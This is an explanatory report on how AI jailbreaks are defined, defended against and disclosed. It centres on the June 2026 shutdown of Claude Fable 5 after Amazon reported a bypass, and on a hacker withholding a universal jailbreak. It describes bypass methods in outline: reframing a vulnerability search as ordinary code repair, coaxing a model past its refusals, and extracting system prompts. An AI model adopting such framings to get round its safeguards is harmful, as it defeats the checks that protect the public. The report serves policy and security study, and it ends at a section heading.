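# Why AI jailbreak findings may be withheld from publication and from government

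## What a jailbreak is and how security flaws are normally reported

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make them, called developers, worry most about help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to stop misuse, including training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and checking accounts. People outside these companies regularly find jailbreaks. The finder, who may be a hobbyist, a rival company or a government tester, then has to decide whom to tell, if anyone.

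Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software customarily tells the maker in private, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. This custom took decades to settle, and it rests on assumptions about what a report can lead to that might not hold for AI models.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks reword a forbidden request or surround it with other text so that the model no longer treats it as forbidden. Some unblock much more than others. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Ben Hayum calls a jailbreak universal if the same technique draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A jailbreak that works for only one or a few requests is called non-universal or, more commonly, narrow.

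Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category below these, the minor jailbreak, which gets past a safeguard but reaches only material that was very unlikely to do harm.

The term "universal jailbreak" has more than one definition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, counts a jailbreak as universal if it consistently works on a majority of the test questions within one field, such as weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's launch post for its model Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, used a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak lets the user interact with the model as if the safeguards were not there. A technique that worked on most chemistry questions and nothing else would meet the paper's definition but arguably not the launch post's. So when a company calls a finding "non-universal", the meaning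 depends on which definition it is using.

Breadth is also only part of what makes a jailbreak dangerous. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partner companies that scores breadth and three other things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone else could obtain the technique. The draft illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could have found it would score as severe, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. A finder working alone may have trouble judging how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, because that requires knowing what all the other models and tools can do.

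### Refusal training and safety classifiers

The older defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests it considers dangerous. The same system then judges the request and answers it, so a prompt that defeats the judgement also gets the answer. Developers have therefore added safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run beside the main model, check the request and the answer as it appears, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. A harmful request then has to get past several systems instead of one.

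Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules about what to allow. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals (the warfare agents and close precursors that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly). The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that it needed 23% more computing, and it refused 0.38% of real traffic, which is a large number of requests for a popular model. Their newer design runs a check that uses very little computing on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check that uses more. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

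The developer decides what happens after a classifier fires. With Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a weaker model takes over the request. In early data Anthropic published at launch, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback.

No classifier perfectly separates harmless requests from harmful ones. This is especially hard in cybersecurity, because a request to find the weak points in a piece of code may come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to break in. Wherever the developer sets the threshold for blocking, the classifier will block some harmless requests (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives), and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

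Anthropic draws it well inside harmless territory on purpose. The strip of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway is what Anthropic calls the safety margin, and for Fable 5 the company made it much larger than for any earlier model. The practical effect shows in the four classes into which Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. The classifiers should block all of these.
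- High-risk dual use, such as developing working attacks on software, which professional testers do legitimately every day. Fable 5 blocks these too, until the company has better means of telling who is asking.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic does not regard this class as very worrying, yet the classifiers still block a large share of it. Most of the safety margin lies here.
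- Benign use, such as debugging or installing patches. Any block here is a mistake.

The margin also makes small bypasses less dangerous. If safeguards start blocking well short of dangerous material, a prompt that gets slightly past them usually produces something harmless, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A person can therefore truthfully report bypassing a model's safeguards, and the company can be right to reply that nothing dangerous came out. An outsider who has seen neither the prompt nor the output can't easily tell how serious such a case is, and the developer has an obvious interest in calling it minor.

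A safety margin also blocks harmless questions from ordinary users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and people asking about their own lab results were switched to the weaker model. Two months later Anthropic narrowed the block, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's testing. A cut that large suggests that the original setting had caught many harmless questions.

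### Why no developer promises complete resistance

A wide margin makes jailbreaks rarer but does not eliminate them. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant. According to CNAS, this is because a model or classifier learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from a finite set of examples, so it learns only an approximation. Better examples improve the approximation, but some requests will always be unlike anything in the training data, and the system will misclassify some of them. A developer could in principle block nearly everything, but the product would then have little commercial value.

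Developers aim instead to make jailbreaks take more time and effort to find, and they have made measurable progress. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack successive versions of their classifiers, using eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. Testers found four jailbreaks for the older design that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Each took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such jailbreak for an improved design, after 100 hours. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final version, no one got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

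That last result depends on who looked for a universal jailbreak and how long they had. According to a footnote in the same paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version that had also withstood the paid testers, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Resistance also varies widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A skilled team can jailbreak even the more resistant models. SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government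 body that tests models and their safeguards, took only a few hours to get a jailbreak working on the launch version of Fable 5 for single questions about software flaws. With about two days of testing, the institute extended it to tasks with several steps, though not to a complete long attack. The institute cautioned that its testing period was too short for these times to show how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

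Developers will therefore still need people to tell them about jailbreaks they have missed. Anthropic has said that it expects more jailbreaks of its models and wants itself and its safety partners to find the major ones before malicious users do.

### How finders report flaws in ordinary software

Software companies have had the same need for much longer. The practice that developed in response is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. The standard account of CVD comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which receives reports of flaws and helps the parties deal with them. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the aim as reducing the attacker's advantage while a repair is under way.

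1. Private report. The finder writes up the flaw in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and sends it to the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the product. CERT/CC advises vendors to presume good faith, on the grounds that a person who has taken the trouble to write in probably wants the problem solved.
2. Confirmation. The vendor checks that the flaw is real. Many reports are vague, or describe something the vendor already knows about. Valid reports then go into a queue by urgency, because no team can repair everything on the day it arrives.
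3. Embargo. Both sides keep the flaw from the public while the vendor works on it, typically for a few months. The more people who know and the longer the wait, the likelier a leak. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.
4. Fix. The vendor writes and tests a patch, or at least a workaround, and the person who reported the flaw can confirm that it works.
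5. Advisory. The vendor publishes a notice describing the flaw and the remedy, and the finder and any coordinator may publish their own. The standard terms of HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others, call for the two sides to discuss their plans beforehand and publish at the same time where possible.
6. Credit. The advisory customarily names the finder, who can now write about the work and put it on a CV.

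Users still have to install the patch after all this, and a published flaw remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not.

The process can break down, most often because the vendor does not reply or keeps asking for more time. The finder can then bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC or a national response team. CERT/CC also accepts that when coordination has clearly failed, publishing early may do more good than withholding information that users could act on. Vendors know this, so a finder who is free to publish eventually has some leverage over a vendor that would prefer to do nothing. Much of the custom's force seems to come from that leverage.

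### Where the custom came from

The custom is a compromise in a long dispute over how much to tell the public. Some vendors preferred that nobody publish anything, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. Some finders agreed because they hoped attackers would never come across a flaw that nobody mentioned. Advocates of full disclosure released everything, often including working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. They published on mailing lists such as BugTraq and Full Disclosure. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out their argument that full disclosure lets customers learn what is wrong with the products they have bought and demand repairs, and lets other researchers check the finding.

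Secrecy removed the pressure on vendors to fix flaws, while full disclosure gave attackers the details at the same time as everyone else. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before the details are published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call it a "hard-won compromise" in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a jailbreak researcher and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, so they write from the perspective of people who find flaws, but their description matches CERT/CC's.

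CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988. Formal standards came later. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they handle reports internally. By the time CERT/CC published its full guide in 2017, CyberScoop noted, even the US Justice Department had issued guidelines for organisations that wanted to set up a reporting process. The US government's stated position is that responsible disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the great majority of cases. Anthropic quotes this position in defence of letting its models look for flaws.

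Each party gives something up. The vendor gets a warning and time to act on it, but loses the power to suppress the finding. The finder accepts a delay in return for credit and some assurance that the vendor will treat the report as help. The main drawback is that users are exposed during the embargo to a flaw they have not heard of, but in return they usually get a fix when they learn about it.

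### What a finder can do with a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak has roughly the same choices as someone who finds a software flaw, though the usual reporting practices suit AI models less well. The obvious choice is to tell the developer. Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, often on condition that they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal the information it covers. Others have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks.

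The finder can publish instead, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers do so on the social network X. Publication brings recognition and may force the developer to fix the flaw quickly, but it also makes the technique available to anyone while it still works. Announcing the jailbreak and withholding the method greatly reduces this risk but leaves others unable to check the claim.

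A third party can coordinate between the finder and the developer, as CERT/CC does for software. This route is only beginning to exist for AI. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The finder can also report to a government. The natural recipient would be UK AISI in Britain and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. In late June 2026, CNAS was still urging the US government to set up a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing them and judging how serious they are.

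Someone who finds a jailbreak can also sell it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may prefer the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels.

The finder can also choose to say nothing. Silence takes no effort and carries no legal risk from an NDA or an angry company. But it protects users only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw, and CERT/CC warns finders not to count on that, because if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too.

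Under coordinated disclosure, a finder can normally assume that the product will survive the report. The vendor may be briefly embarrassed, and then it releases a patch. In June 2026, however, a report about Fable 5 ended with US export controls and the model offline for every user. A finder who saw that happen may believe that a jailbreak is real and needs repair, yet not want to cause another shutdown. It is hard to establish how many finders reason this way because, as CERT/CC points out, flaws that people keep to themselves leave little data. But the incentive is clear enough to ask how finders' choices change when a report may lead a government to restrict the model itself.

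## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and by the night of June 12 it had withdrawn the model from every customer. The US government had learned of a jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and had responded with export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Most accounts of that first week rely on unnamed officials and people close to the two companies. These accounts conflict on points that matter to anyone deciding whether to report a jailbreak, such as who told whom first and whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

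### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A newer dispute was over access to Mythos, a family of models with strong hacking abilities that includes Fable 5. Anthropic had given Mythos only to partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off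 a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So at least part of the government wanted controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak of the model.

The events of the week, in Eastern time, ran roughly as follows.

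- Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- Thursday, June 11. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else and mentioned that his researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also stressed that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other companies.
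- Thursday evening and Friday morning. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
- Friday, June 12, 1 p.m. By the account of an Anthropic source, the government telephoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. An official told Axios that the administration had by then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
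- 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- About 10 p.m. Users lost access.

### What Amazon told Anthropic, and what others told the government

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon should have told Anthropic first and given it time to fix the flaw. Amazon probably did tell Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic before Jassy's call, but they give no date. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had written in *Fix this code*, also for Fortune, that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact.

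Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday, and Jassy spoke to Bessent that Thursday. If Amazon's researchers were testing the public release, then even on the account most favorable to Amazon, Anthropic had at most about two days' warning. Developers of ordinary software usually get a few months.

It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding. In Herrera and Nolan's version, Jassy brought it up. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report in which an unnamed source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Amazon's only public comment, that governments often seek its advice on security risks, is consistent with both versions. A company has much less choice about disclosure when the White House asks it a question than when it raises the subject itself.

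Even less is known about the other callers. Axios does not name the five companies or describe what they reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. No public evidence supports a claim that strong, and Anthropic's understanding on June 12 was that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Some of the callers may have been passing on the same worry.

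The NSA's role is also unclear. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the agency to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, later tested both the June safeguards and the improved ones, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers consider both extraordinarily strong. Both findings could be right, since strong safeguards can still have gaps, but they would support very different decisions about whether to leave a model online.

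### Why a ban on foreign nationals removed the model for everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, but it did not order a shutdown. Under US export law, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" even if that person is in the United States. The requirement therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

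To comply and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, the order took effect at once, and Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company switched off both models for all customers and kept its other models available.

Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the administration may have wanted the full shutdown. This is an outside expert's inference, but it is consistent with Friday afternoon's phone call, in which officials asked for the models to be taken down entirely.

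The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The powers were not designed for publicly available AI systems whose users send requests over the internet and never receive the model itself. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic had only hours to respond, too little time for a legal challenge, which takes months.

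### What the report showed

Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. The fullest public description is by Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic privately sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did much the same work when the researchers framed the task as ordinary code repair.

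The model found several flaws this way, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Security teams call such a demonstration a proof of concept and use it to confirm that a problem is real. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these demonstrations had worried the company most (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

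Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the single demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. If Haiku, the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models, can write the demonstration, an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into writing it.

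Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a large stake in the result. But the open letter discussed below makes similar claims about other models, and nobody on the government's side has publicly shown an output from the report that only Fable 5 could have written.

There is a stronger objection even if Anthropic's results are correct. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block searches for software flaws, and they failed to. The flaws in the test were old, planted or simple because the researchers chose them, and a safety classifier that lets such a request through presumably can't distinguish a well-known flaw from an undiscovered one. The same method might then have worked on code where Mythos-class ability does make a difference. On this view, the harmless output is little evidence that the bypass was harmless. Kahn makes the related point that the model has to find a flaw before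 it can repair it, so the process that helps a defender could also show an attacker where to look.

Anthropic's answer depends on its safety margin of probably harmless requests, which includes finding simple flaws. The company regards the Amazon technique as a borderline case that reached one behaviour inside that margin and nothing beyond it. This answers the charge that the safeguards collapsed, but it doesn't quite settle whether the technique would have helped with a harder target, because the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, suggests testing this on real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not exploit. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the code through Fable 5 with the Amazon technique, and the result would be compared with attempts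 using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In her article, Moussouris denies that the finding was a bypass, arguing that defenders routinely ask for repairs and tests. But Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* quotes her telling TechCrunch that the method is "a guardrail bypass technique", and that no bypass is needed for other models because they often answer the direct question. The second description seems more accurate. By the definition used here, Amazon had found a real jailbreak, and the help it yielded was freely available elsewhere.

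### The government's case

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI and crypto czar, gave the official account in a post on X on Saturday, June 13. He wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had reported a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak was not serious. The administration then issued the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem.

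Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a bypass that let people operate one. The argument has some force, because Anthropic had told the public for two months that these abilities were too dangerous for general release. Officials who believed it had reason to treat any gap in the safeguards as urgent. They were also alarmed for other reasons. According to Senator Mark Warner, whose account TechSpot reports citing The Economist, the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours in an authorised test. Mythos was tested without Fable 5's safeguards, so the result is evidence of what the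 model could do without them, but it doesn't show how easily they could be bypassed.

Other officials complained about Anthropic's conduct. Fox Business reported that the government had told the company this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order on AI security. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the order set up a voluntary 30-day period for the government to vet the most advanced models. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. This is true, but it applies to every developer, and Anthropic had openly acknowledged the risk at launch. Concern about the models was bipartisan. The law firm Steptoe notes that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, called their reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

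A source close to Anthropic disputed the central charge, telling Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Another told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Part of the conflict may come from confusing a request to withdraw the model with a request to repair the flaw. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw the model on Friday afternoon, and it argued in a statement that night against recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak. The only evidence on whether it also declined to repair the flaw is the two sides' conflicting accounts.

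The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. If the administration had several grievances, Amazon's report may have been more a trigger for the controls than their cause, and the same report about another developer might not have led to controls.

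### The critics' case

Moussouris argued that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report without making the model worse at defence. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it. Any safeguard that stops attackers from misusing these abilities will also stop some defenders from using them. She added that American export controls do not cover foreign and open-weight models, and that these models would match Mythos within months. She had helped renegotiate the 2013 international controls on intrusion software, whose wording accidentally covered defensive work.

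Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday, June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media soon afterwards counted 126, including at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives, and Axios later put the number at nearly 150. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They asked for rules made through a democratic process and grounded in scientific evidence, and for restrictions no wider than public safety required. Defense One (2026) reports that they also wanted transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given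 to remediate", much as coordinated disclosure gives software vendors time to fix flaws.

The letter is good evidence of what security professionals feared but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report when they signed, as Moussouris acknowledged. SC Media also found critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, objected that some signatories were now playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, since only Glasswing partners had access.

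Warner, a Democrat who wants more oversight of AI, accepted that export restrictions on advanced models might sometimes be justified. He told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that such decisions need a transparent process with consistent standards, and he questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had driven this one.

Some officials responded to Moussouris's criticism by attacking her, and none of their reported remarks addressed her reading of the report. Axios reported that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and faulted Anthropic for bringing her in. Praise for her analysis from Chris Krebs also counted against her. Krebs led the federal cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him for contradicting claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department,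 which issued the controls, and she helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by that Tuesday. They cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards that could not be bypassed at all. If officials did insist on that, no developer could have complied, because no known method makes a model immune to jailbreaks. Sacks said publicly that Anthropic only had to repair the reported flaw, which was achievable. Someone close to the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might be enough if it left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

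The eventual settlement resembled Sacks's version. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it blocks that specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic judges it too little to help an attacker. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, and it began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon and other companies. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after more than 18 days offline.

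Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A year earlier, no American developer had needed such approval. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

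The fix made defenders' work harder. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and each flagged request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company gave no figure for the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government would not single them out. By Anthropic's comparison, the classifier withholds help that an attacker can get from Kimi K2.7, so the security benefit looks small. It would be larger if the technique also worked on harder targets, an open question that thezvi's experiment was meant to settle.

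### What finders and companies could learn

Amazon had little control over what happened once the report reached the government. Jassy had expressed concern about every company's models, but the government restricted only one company's. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls to follow. Anthropic also passed the report to an outside expert, who publicly described its method within days. A finder who wants to avoid both a shutdown and publicity might reasonably tell only the developer, or nobody.

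A second lesson is that the response to a report may not match the severity of the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, a minor flaw gets a minor response, so a finder can report it without much thought. Here, a finding that other models could reproduce led to the removal of a product that, by Anthropic's description, served hundreds of millions of people. No published threshold let finders tell in advance which reports would have that effect. However, an official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level of Mythos. The Decoder, citing The Information, also reported that the government was unlikely to extend the restriction to other developers. Someone with a jailbreak for an older or weaker model therefore had less reason to fear causing a ban.

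The episode showed companies that a jailbreak report can hurt a competitor. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and a finding that would normally have led to a quiet repair kept its best public model off the market for over two weeks. A rival with a similar finding now has a commercial reason to take it to Washington first. Nothing shows that any of the callers in June acted for that reason, and five of them remain unnamed. Amazon's motives are especially unclear. GeekWire puts its investment in Anthropic at $13 billion, with plans for up to $20 billion more, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. But as a large cloud provider, it also had reason to appear serious about security and stay on good terms with the administration. Even unfounded suspicion can do harm. Amazon's own engineers were joking that their company had "snitched",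 and an honest finder who works for a competitor can expect similar suspicion.

The shutdown gave developers reason to reconsider how open to be. Anthropic had told the government about the release in advance and publicly admitted that jailbreaks were likely, and officials later used that admission against it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Axios reported that security experts warned that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders already rely on. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that they expected companies to stop defying the White House. These forecasts were made within days of the shutdown. Anthropic itself, however, promised to give the government more information.

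In December 2026, Anthropic was again holding models back, this time by choice. Amodei had announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic's strongest public model at the time was Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the model the government had restricted.

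## A jailbreaker who held back a finding in July 2026

Pliny the Liberator is the online name of a hacker known for jailbreaking new AI models soon after their release. On June 10, 2026, the day after Fable 5 came out, he announced that he had jailbroken it, and he posted examples. On July 24, after the Fable 5 shutdown, he said that he had a universal jailbreak but would hold it back, citing the political climate and his fear of more "model bans".

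In July he said that fear of government action had changed what he disclosed, whereas most of the June warnings were predictions about what other people would do. But this is one person's account of a jailbreak that outsiders can't examine.

### The June publication

Pliny built his reputation on openness. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview with him and fellow hacker John V, describes their 28-member group, BT6, as devoted to "radical transparency" and open-source security research. According to its introduction, Pliny turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic and rejects crippling models in the name of safety.

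On June 10 he wrote on X that he had used several AI agents to get around Fable 5's restrictions and obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, its spokesperson said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all large language models. The safety classifiers run separately, so getting past a refusal does not switch them off. The company also examined his examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign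 that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic was using the word only for a technique that defeats its core safeguards and gives real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But refusal training is a safeguard too, so a prompt that defeats it is a jailbreak in the usual sense even if the answer is harmless. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic itself released a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that includes an "Informational" level for those that give attackers nothing new. If the company described Pliny's examples accurately, the cybersecurity ones would belong at that level. The system prompt matters even less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

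Nobody independent appears to have checked the examples. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the bypass as a fact and did not discuss Anthropic's denial. Better evidence comes from 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for AI flaws. It tested Anthropic's models against catalogues of known attacks and counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, though the shutdown cut the Fable 5 testing short. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. Even so, while its count does not show whether Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5, it makes it likely that the model could be jailbroken in June, with much more difficulty than its predecessors.

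0DIN also named Pliny's post as the "proximate cause" of the export controls, but the reporting, including Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), points to Amazon instead. On June 12, two days after Pliny's post, Anthropic said it had not been told of even a narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Officials may have seen the post and worried about it, but the reporting doesn't show that they acted on it. Pliny could still have believed that he had helped cause the shutdown, because people in his own field were saying so.

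### The July statement

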